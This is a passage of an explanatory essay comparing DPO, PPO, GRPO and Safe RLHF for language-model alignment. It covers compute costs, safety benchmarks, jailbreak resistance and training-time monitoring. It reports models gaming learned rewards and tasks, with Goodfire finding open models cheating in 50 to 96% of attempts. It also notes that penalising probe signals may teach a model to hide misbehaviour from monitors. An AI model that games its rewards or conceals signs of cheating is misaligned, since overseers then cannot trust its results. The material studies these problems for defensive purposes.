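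*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) constructs an extreme case in which DPO fails. The reference model writes one of two answers, each half the time, and never a third. The dataset contains a single label, preferring the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, even if the trained model writes the third answer 90% of the time. PPO would prevent this because it generates answers during training and penalises any that the reference model would not write. The case proves that DPO can fail this way, but not that it usually does. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also treats the DPO and RLHF objectives as equivalent only under certain conditions. But the corrected method it proposes beat DPO by only 0.55 points on one chat benchmark and 3.7 on another, so the theoretical gap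 may matter little in ordinary conversation.

### GRPO's advantage from a group of answers

Suppose a reward model gives the four answers in a GRPO group scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are

−1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4

The update makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. Scores ten times closer together, from 0.515 to 0.585, would have produced the same advantages, even though such small differences might be errors by the reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

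The group average is also a noisy estimate, though generating more answers reduces the noise. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the noise as proportional to 1 ÷ √(number of answers), so the average of 4 answers is four times as noisy as the average of 64.

In its usual form, GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, a problem that sampling more answers doesn't solve. A good critic could show which step went wrong, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic for this purpose. However, a good critic is hard to train for language models. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which gives the critic little information about earlier tokens.

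### Memory and generation compared with PPO

A common rule of thumb is that a model being trained takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer states, while a model that only scores answers takes 2. The table applies this rule to 7-billion-parameter models and leaves out the KV cache and other temporary data.

| Method | Large models | Memory | Answers generated during training |
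|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Actor, critic, reward model, reference model | 252 GB | Often one per prompt |
| GRPO with a reward model | Actor, reward model, reference model | 140 GB | Several per prompt |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | Actor, reference model | 126 GB | Several per prompt |
| DPO | Actor, reference model | 126 GB | None |

Dropping the critic saves 44% here, in line with the estimate of close to half in *What Broke & Why*. A smaller critic would reduce the saving, since the overhead of PPO's extra training depends on the critic's design, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

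GRPO with a verifiable reward needs the same memory as DPO but far more computation. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update. Over 10,400 updates, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. DPO would have generated none during training. GRPO doesn't necessarily generate more answers per update than PPO, but it covers fewer questions, because PPO could have spread the same 512 answers over 512 different questions.

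### Why developers adopted them

Lower cost is one of several reasons developers give for using these methods. Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". They considered RLHF complex and often unstable, and wanted to avoid generating text during training and extensive tuning. A developer persuaded by that description might have chosen DPO to save engineers' time even if GPUs had been free.

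Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had tried PPO and found that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially at following instructions. Because DPO was better in both respects, the decision doesn't show whether Meta would have accepted a worse model to save compute. Meta's process was also more complex than the simplest form of DPO. It still trained a reward model, which it used to select good answers for supervised training, and it ran DPO mainly on recent preference data collected with its best models from earlier rounds.

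DeepSeek's explanation gives more weight to resource use. *DeepSeekMath* describes the critic as "a substantial memory and computational burden". DeepSeek later compared PPO and GRPO on maths problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at first, but the result depended on λ, a setting that determines how much an early token's advantage depends on the final reward and how much on the critic's estimates along the way.

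With λ at 0.95, which DeepSeek called the default in most open-source PPO software, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The critic's estimates therefore largely determine what the actor learns about early tokens. With λ at 1, the final reward counts fully, so PPO relied less on its critic, and it did better, coming close to GRPO. A team that tested only the default setting would have wrongly concluded that GRPO learns much better, much as Bailey's colleagues drew conclusions from untuned Cray code.

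Tuned PPO scored almost as well as GRPO, so DeepSeek based its preference for GRPO on the overhead of PPO's critic and the extra runs needed to tune PPO. This is the clearest case of a developer choosing a method because it uses less compute. It also shows why saving compute and keeping a method simple are hard to separate, because a method that is difficult to tune uses more compute.

DeepSeek also had technical reasons to choose GRPO over PPO, apart from saving compute and memory. In long reasoning, a model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a critic can't easily predict the final reward from a partial answer. PPO also usually applies a penalty at each token for drifting from the reference model, which may discourage long answers.

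GRPO's later spread was partly due to teams imitating DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes the method as "popular due to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1". *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists GRPO for several of them, including Skywork-OR1, Light-R1 and DeepScaleR. A team that wants to reproduce a result has a good reason to copy the method regardless of how much compute it needs, although the TinyZero project used PPO.

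Compute requirements particularly influence which methods developers use for safety training. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) attributes DPO's popularity in safety training to its efficiency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares methods and recommends PPO for the highest quality and complex reasoning, and DPO for style, safety and limited compute.

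But computing requirements can't be the whole explanation, because developers of reasoning models would then have chosen DPO over GRPO. They accepted having to generate millions of long answers because the actor had to try solutions that no existing dataset contained. The reasons quoted above also concern a method's computing requirements, and none involves a published speed figure for a training framework. They therefore support the idea that these requirements affect the choice of method, but not that framework advertising does.

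### Xu and colleagues' safety test

Xu and colleagues ran an early comparison of DPO and PPO on safety. They used the Safe RLHF dataset, in which labellers marked each answer as safe or unsafe and said which of two answers was safer and which was more helpful. The team combined these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, after supervised training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Models not used in training then judged the answers, with helpfulness measured relative to a model released by the dataset's creators.

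| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO, after extra supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| DPO, after the same extra training | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
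| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The gap between DPO's 55.4% and PPO's 99.5% exaggerates what a careful developer would lose by using DPO. Much of the problem arose because the dataset's answers were unlike those the starting model would write. Extra training on safe answers and better selection of pairs raised DPO to 95.8%, but that left 4.2% of its answers unsafe, about eight times PPO's 0.5%. Removing the pairs of two safe answers also made the model less helpful, probably because those pairs had taught it which of two acceptable answers was better.

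Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but produced a far less helpful model. In each round, the current model generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Iterative DPO therefore needs the reward model and the generation step that ordinary DPO avoids, which removes much of DPO's efficiency advantage.

PPO needed careful tuning to do well. In a separate programming test, Xu and colleagues' basic version with a small batch size cut the success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%. A developer who uses PPO without these changes may end up with a worse model than before training.

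Two members of the team, Wei Fu and Zhiyu Mei, also led the work on ReaL, which speeds up PPO, so they had some interest in PPO doing well. The team also didn't match the methods' computing costs. A fair test at equal cost would let a team using DPO spend its savings on better data or fresh answers. The results for iterative DPO suggest this could close the gap with PPO in safety but perhaps not in helpfulness.

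### Comparisons across datasets and data sources

PPO had a much smaller advantage in a second test. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets, using the same labelled data for both methods. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across all skills and 2.3 points higher on safety. The safety score combined a test of toxic language with one that also checks for unnecessary refusals. Before preference training, the model scored 91.8 on safety.

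| Preference data | DPO, safety score | PPO, safety score |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

All of PPO's advantage in safety came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. On the other four datasets, DPO scored an average of 0.2 points higher. Ivison and colleagues suspected that Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, PPO's advantage was that it lost only about half as much safety as DPO when the labels were bad. With DPO, the choice of dataset changed the safety score by 26 points, more than twice the largest difference between the methods. Using DPO and spending the savings on better labels could therefore be the safer decision.

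Neither test shows whether DPO's weakness comes from the lack of newly generated answers or from some other difference. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of newly generated answers by using the same loss, IPO, in every run and changing only where the answers came from. In the online version, the current actor generated the answers and a model fitted to the original preference data labelled them. The offline version learned directly from the fixed dataset, as DPO does.

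At the same distance from the starting model, the online version generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent, as judged by a separate preference model. The result is more convincing because the team tried many settings for the offline version but only one set for the online version. In both versions, quality rose and then fell as the actor moved further from the starting model, even though its training score kept improving. Generating new answers raised peak quality but did not prevent this reward gaming.

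Online training's advantage at the peak was smaller on Anthropic's harmlessness data than on summarisation or helpfulness. Tang and colleagues matched the runs by distance from the starting model, not by compute, and acknowledged that online training uses more compute. They also found that larger actors did not close the gap, but offline data resembling the starting model's answers helped. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO and Meta's use of recent preference data follow the same principle.

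This is mildly reassuring for GRPO. It still trains on newly generated answers, which seem to account for much of PPO's advantage over DPO, and it drops the critic, which Tang and colleagues' online method also lacked.

Framework builders' own tests add little evidence on whether PPO or DPO gives better results. In their first OpenRLHF paper, Hu and colleagues compared each method's model with the supervised model they both started from. On 160 prompts judged by GPT-4, PPO won 63.5% of its comparisons against that model and DPO won 60.1%, each with a standard error of about 3.8 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points, which is larger than the difference. A test would need roughly 3,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. PPO's answers were also 12% longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

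### Harmful answers, jailbreaks and reward gaming since 2025

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares PPO, DPO and GRPO on small, more recent models. PPO had the highest average score on SmolLM-3B (4.94, compared with 4.70 for DPO and 4.69 for GRPO) but the lowest on Llama-3.2-3B (6.23, compared with 6.45 for DPO and 6.36 for GRPO). None of these scores differed by more than 0.15 from the model's score before alignment training, so the test can't show much about which method is better. It also measured skills such as maths and writing, not safety.

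Some recent work shows that methods based on DPO can produce safe models. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) introduces a version of DPO that learns from ranked lists of answers and scores the safety of a model's reasoning separately from that of its final answer. Of the safety methods compared, it produced the lowest average rates of unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers. It also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) well and preserved general reasoning ability. The extra safety scores probably account for part of these results, so ordinary DPO on ordinary preference data might not do as well.

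The examples used in training also affect resistance to jailbreaks. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) tested DPO, supervised safety training and a combination of the two on Llama 3.1 8B. All three improved with more examples of jailbreak techniques in the training data, and the combination refused harmful requests while still handling safe ones well. With the same DPO training, two other models were weaker at recognising harmful requests of kinds they had not seen, so a DPO recipe tested on one model may not protect another equally well.

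A more basic concern is that DPO may leave harmful abilities in place. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a finding by Lee and colleagues that DPO teaches a model to bypass harmful behaviour learned in its original training but does not remove it. This could help explain why jailbreaks work. But it counts against DPO in particular only if PPO removes such behaviour more thoroughly. PPO may not, because it also starts from an existing model and penalises large changes to it.

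*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports that GRPO training with several rewards raised the average alignment score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.10, to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.08. These scores came from the measures used as rewards in training, so the gains could partly reflect reward gaming. The researchers didn't compare GRPO with PPO or DPO because a full comparison was beyond their resources. PPO's resource demands therefore also limit the evidence, since a team that can't train with it can't easily find out whether it is safer.

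Training with GRPO can exploit flaws in a learned reward. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model, using GRPO and their own new method. Between steps 150 and 450, the training reward rose from 36.7 to 45.2 with GRPO and from 51.3 to 70.3 with the new method. The researchers evaluated the models from step 150 because later ones had higher rewards but did worse on AlpacaEval, a separate test of chat quality. By step 150, both methods had improved AlpacaEval results considerably. The problem was training too long against an imperfect reward, which is also a known risk with PPO.

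Even studies that use several methods rarely give each one the same amount of computing. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) used half of the dataset to train one small model with PPO, but a fifth with GRPO and DPO. For larger models it used a tenth with every method, but the amount of computing still differed because DPO generates no answers during training. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) ran DPO in one framework with a batch size of 16, and GRPO in verl with a batch size of 512 and 16 answers per prompt. It is reasonable for a team to choose settings that suit each method, but the differences make it impossible to say which method gives more safety for the same amount of computing.

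The premise that methods that need less compute are less safe has some support in the case of DPO. Training once with DPO on a fixed dataset carries a higher risk of unsafe behaviour than well-tuned PPO if the data are poor or unlike the model's own answers. With suitable data, the difference can shrink or disappear. None of these studies shows that GRPO is less safe than PPO when both use the same rewards.

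### Verifiable rewards change the goal of training

GRPO's main effect on safety may come from the rewards that developers use with it. A learned reward model imitates people's judgements, while a verifiable reward checks a narrower condition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the change as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model. The actor therefore learns different behaviour, even though the mathematics is the same. A program that passes every test earns the full reward even if it stores users' passwords unprotected. A learned reward model might have given this program a lower score if its labellers had noticed such faults.

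DeepSeek said it used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks because it had seen models game learned rewards in large training runs, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more compute and complicated the process. Resistance to reward gaming is one of the two safety outcomes that matter most here, so the option that needed less compute was also partly a safer one. Rule-based checks take no GPU memory, but running programs against their tests is slow, so DeepSeek ran them alongside other stages.

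The resulting improvement can be narrow, as it was for R1-Zero. The model's reward depended only on a correct answer and the right format, weighted equally. Its score on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. The reward did not measure harm, so the training did not directly encourage the model to refuse dangerous requests.

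For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek brought back learned reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. The second stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer training with them could lead to reward gaming. The prompts for this training included 12,000 on harmlessness and about 80,000 questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek therefore took on the extra work of reward models only where it couldn't check the answers.

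Developers who reproduce only the reasoning stage leave out the safety reward. *Reasoning Curriculum*, for example, rewarded only correctness in its maths training and dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to encourage exploration. Dropping the penalty saves the reference model's memory and computation, leaving the actor as the only large model. The penalty is less necessary for preventing reward gaming when the reward is an exact check, but it also helps to preserve the starting model's other behaviour, including any earlier safety training. DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero but set it to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the current actor every 400 steps. The actor could therefore gradually move much further from the starting model.

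This matters less for a model that had no safety training to lose, or one that gets it afterwards. Developers can also use verifiable rewards outside maths and programming. The Olmo 3 team used them for following precise instructions, such as a length limit, and for questions from many academic subjects. It is much harder to check with a fixed rule whether an answer could help someone cause harm, because that depends on the request and on what the reader could do with the answer. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a broad shift from training for instruction following, safety and general quality toward training for long reasoning, tools and verifiable tasks. Faster GRPO software makes the latter cheaper, but a developer who wants a safe model still has to pay for safety labels and a way to train on them.

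## Safe RLHF and larger reward models: what extra safety components cost

Training a model to avoid harmful answers usually requires additions such as safety labels, another model to score answers, or a larger reward model. Safe RLHF, which a team at Peking University introduced in 2023, adds the first two.

### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, a labeller gives one overall preference between two answers, even when the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised reply is more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the law is safer. The team therefore collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, along with safety labels. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and financial crime.

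Labellers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of judgements, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). This improvement required no change to the training software.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. One part of the cost model's loss pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the safer one. The other part pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. This boundary at zero makes it possible to set a limit on harm. An ordinary reward model has no such boundary, because its training depends only on differences between answers.

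### The constraint and its multiplier

Safe RLHF looks for the actor with the highest average reward among those that satisfy

average cost ≤ threshold

The team would have preferred to limit the cost of every single answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. To enforce the limit on the average, the software subtracts the cost from the reward, weighted by a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier. Leaving aside PPO's clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the actor trains on

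combined score = (reward − λ × cost) ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4, while a harmful but useful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2. With λ at 1, the refusal scores 2.5 and the harmful answer 1.5, so training favours the refusal. With λ at 0.2, the scores are 1.5 and 3.8, and training favours the harmful answer. The two scores are equal when λ is about 0.67.

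The software adjusts λ during training:

log of new λ = log of old λ + α × λ × (average cost − threshold)

Here α sets how fast λ adjusts. In the second and third rounds of training, the team set α to 0.04 and the threshold to −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the average is 2 above the threshold, so λ rises to about 1.08 and harm counts for more in the next update. If the average cost is instead −5, λ falls to about 0.92 and helpfulness counts for more.

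Safe RLHF compared its adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the multiplier. Adjusting the multiplier takes almost no computation. It may even save some, because finding a good fixed weight requires repeated training runs.

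### Results over three rounds

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the rate had fallen to 2.45%, as judged by the project's labellers. In each round, the team collected new answers from the latest model, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the actor.

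| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the team's own attacks on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Reward model's accuracy in ranking pairs | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model's accuracy in ranking pairs | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model's accuracy in telling safe from unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Main change in the actor's answers | Lower cost | Fewer harmful answers | Higher reward, safety maintained |

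The cost model became less accurate at telling safe answers from unsafe ones after the first round, probably because the remaining failures were subtler. For example, when asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round actor refused but then discussed knives and guns. By the third round, the cost model misclassified roughly one answer in seven, so it could not have confirmed a harmful-response rate of 2.45%. The human labels make that figure credible and show that the actor had not merely learned to exploit the cost model's errors.

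In human comparisons with Alpaca-7B, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, so it did not become safe by refusing everything. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the cost model, because the later rounds also added new attack prompts and fresh labels, and the team did not train an ordinary PPO model through the same three rounds. It did compare the two methods for the first round, training ordinary PPO on the same answers but with a single overall preference. Ordinary PPO made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did.

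Xu and colleagues' later PPO test complicates that result. They merged the separate labels into one preference by a fixed rule and trained without a cost model, and their model gave 99.5% safe answers on the project's dataset. The two experiments used different starting models and judges, so their rates aren't comparable. But they suggest that the separate labels may matter more than the separate cost model. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit with four models instead of five.

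### Criticism and cheaper variants

A limit on average cost allows a few very harmful answers if the others are safe enough. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 12 average −3.3, which meets a limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

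Other critics object to the memory and computation Safe RLHF requires. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model, with "high memory and computational costs". The paper proposes a version based on DPO, as did *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). SafeDPO also replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a cost model but proposes a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. This conflicts with the original team's result for fixed weights, although a penalty doesn't have to be a simple weighted sum like theirs.

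*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer. This moves the extra computation from training to inference, which training benchmarks don't measure.

Researchers have also extended Safe RLHF despite the extra computation it requires. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same alternating updates, first to the model and then to the Lagrange multiplier, to train models that handle images as well as text.

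### Five lines of code

Sheng and colleagues timed PPO, Safe RLHF and ReMax on the same cluster of up to 128 GPUs. ReMax drops the critic but generates an additional answer to each prompt for comparison. In verl, the main PPO loop takes eight lines of code, and Safe RLHF adds five more for the cost model and an extra loss on ordinary text. Adding Safe RLHF therefore takes little programming once a framework has the necessary components.

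The published speedups compare software frameworks running the same method, so a reader can't tell from them how much computing time the extra safety components add. With 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, verl was 1.68 times faster than OpenRLHF for PPO and 1.71 times faster for Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF speedup would be the same whether an iteration took 100 seconds in verl and 171 in OpenRLHF, or 200 and 342. To find the added time, a reader would have to compare the throughput charts for the two methods, and the difference would include the extra loss as well as the cost model.

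### Counting the arithmetic

A rough count of the arithmetic gives a better idea of the price. A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on it. Per parameter and token, the work in one PPO iteration is

- actor: 2 for generation and 6 for training
- reference model: 2 for scoring
- reward model: 2 for scoring
- critic: 2 for scoring and 6 for training

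The actor and reference model together need 10 units per actor parameter, and the reward model and critic together need another 10 per reward model parameter. DeepSpeed-Chat's advertised runs paired a 13-billion-parameter actor with a 350-million-parameter reward model. If the critic also had 350 million parameters, the total was 13 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 = 133.5 billion units. The total would have been 260 billion if the reward model and critic had been as large as the actor.

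Yao and colleagues put generation at about 20% of the computation in their runs, close to the 19% in this count (26 of 133.5 units). But generation can take most of the time, because it uses the GPUs much less efficiently than scoring and training do. A larger reward model and critic add work only to scoring and training, so doubling the arithmetic less than doubles the time.

The table is based on three assumptions: generation took either 60% or 80% of the time with the small reward model and critic, all other work runs at a constant speed, and the models run one after another. Every row has a 13-billion-parameter actor and reference model.

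| Other models | Units of arithmetic | Relative arithmetic | Relative time, generation 60% | Relative time, generation 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M reward model and critic | 133.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B reward model and critic | 260 | 1.95 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| The same, with a 13B cost model | 286 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 1.28 |
| The same, with a second 13B critic for cost | 390 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.48 |
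| 13B reward and cost models, no critic | 182 | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 70B reward model and critic | 830 | 6.22 | 3.59 | 2.30 |

On these assumptions, full-size reward and critic models would have raised DeepSpeed-Chat's advertised $290 to between $360 and $430. Adding a cost model to a run that already has full-size models increases the time by only 4 to 7%. A measurement from verl supports a similar figure. Sheng and colleagues report that, with four models of equal size, the actor's generation and training took 58.9% of an iteration. The other 12 of the 20 units per parameter therefore took at most 41.1%, so the cost model's 2 units would add at most about 7%.

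Two other parts of Safe RLHF may take more compute than the cost model. One is an extra loss that trains the actor on ordinary text to preserve its existing abilities. If that text has as many tokens as the prompts and answers, this training takes 6 units per parameter, three times as much as the cost model. The other is the calculation of separate advantages for reward and cost, which requires separate estimates of expected reward and expected cost. A second full-size critic would take 8 units, while a single critic with two outputs would add very little. Sheng and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as adding only the cost model, so a developer who uses two critics should expect training to take longer than their timings indicate.

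Memory can be a harder limit than time. By the rule of thumb used to compare PPO and GRPO, DeepSpeed-Chat's set-up needs about 240 gigabytes with the small reward model and 468 with full-size models. Eight 40-gigabyte GPUs have only 320, so a developer using them for the full-size models would have to move data to main memory, train only some of the weights or rent more GPUs. A cost model adds 26 gigabytes and a second critic adds 208, bringing the total to 702, which is more than the 640 available on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

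Most of the extra compute needed for a "larger reward model" therefore goes to the larger critic. GRPO has no critic, which frees compute for additional safety components. A developer using GRPO could run full-size reward and cost models with less arithmetic than PPO needs with a reward model alone, as long as both methods generate the same number of answers.

### Reward model size and gaming

Sheng and colleagues also ran a 13-billion-parameter actor with a reward model and a critic of 70 billion parameters each. Citing earlier work by Anthropic, they wrote that larger reward models and critics "are expected to produce better alignment", but they measured only speed.

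Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the effect of size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive for so many runs, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained actors against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

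gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d measures how far the actor has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score rises at first and then falls, as the actor increasingly exploits the smaller model's errors. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the actor could improve for longer and reached a higher peak. With α at 1, for instance, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

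This is good evidence that size helps, though only against one kind of error. The gold model gave consistent labels, but people disagree and make mistakes. A larger reward model may learn those mistakes more accurately. More training data also reduced gaming, so a developer with a fixed budget might do better to buy more labels than a bigger model. The experiment also had no separate cost model.

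Developers have chosen small reward models partly to save compute. Ouyang and colleagues gave that reason for using a 6-billion-parameter reward model with the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, and added that larger reward models were unstable to train. DeepSpeed-Chat's reward model was even smaller relative to its actor, at 2.7% of the actor's size compared with 3.4% for InstructGPT. Its advertised prices therefore describe a set-up that is probably easier for the actor to exploit than one with a full-size reward model. These prices favour the riskier choice even though the alignment method is still PPO, so a reader who checks only the method's name would miss the difference.

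### Oversight outside the benchmark

Throughput figures for training frameworks leave out the work of monitoring a run for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with five successive layers: activation probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and human staff. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among the company's main ways of measuring alignment.

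Safety work takes resources that could otherwise go to training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning runs until it had better safeguards. Such a pause would not change a framework's throughput, because the throughput formula counts only the seconds in an iteration. Monitoring that runs within the iteration would lower throughput, so a builder who switched it off for a benchmark would report a faster system.

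Monitoring techniques differ greatly in how much computation they need. A second language model that reads each answer once does about as much arithmetic as a cost model of the same size, but it is much slower if it also writes out its reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) calls using a second language model "slow and prohibitively expensive" for the volume of text that AI agents produce.

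Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used probes instead. Its researchers compared a model's internal activity on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction associated with cheating. A probe measures how strongly the activity on a new answer points in that direction. Checking one layer of a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 internal values per layer takes about 16,000 operations per token, while running the model takes about 140 billion. The probes also detected some cheating that language-model monitors had missed.

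Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in this result. Still, its tests show that some form of monitoring is needed, since three leading open models gamed their tasks in 50 to 96% of attempts. Probes take so little compute that a framework could run them on every rollout with almost no loss of throughput. Using the warnings is harder, because penalising a model during training for setting off a probe may teach it to hide the signs instead of behaving better.

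### AI feedback and constitutional classifiers

Efficiency can also make a safeguard easier to adopt, and human labelling is an obvious place to save money. The Safe RLHF team selected 70 labellers from about 200 candidates, paid them an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, and checked at least a tenth of each batch. If each pair takes two minutes, labelling 100,000 pairs costs between $23,000 and $30,000 in wages. That is at least 80 times the $290 that DeepSpeed-Chat advertised for its reinforcement learning stage, so even free training would barely reduce the total cost.

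*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles written by the researchers, and was then trained on the revised answers with supervised learning. Next, a model compared pairs of new answers under the same principles, and its choices were used as the harmlessness labels for reinforcement learning. People still labelled answers for helpfulness. The resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels and gave fewer evasive answers.

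Reading a pair of answers might take 1,500 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 100,000 pairs would cost $150. Longer reasoning about each pair would cost more, but probably still far less than human labour. A small team could then afford safety training it would otherwise have skipped.

The quality of the labels is limited by the model that produces them. In the Safe RLHF team's final comparison, GPT-4's judgements implied that the trained model would beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness about 82% of the time, close to the 80% implied by people's judgements. On helpfulness, GPT-4's judgements implied 80% and people's implied 89%. This suggests that AI judges can measure a large improvement in harmlessness fairly well, but it doesn't show that they detect the subtle failures that remain once a model is mostly safe.

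Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check requests to a deployed model, and the model's answers, for dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules. In the company's tests of the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. But the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a new version increased it by about 1%.

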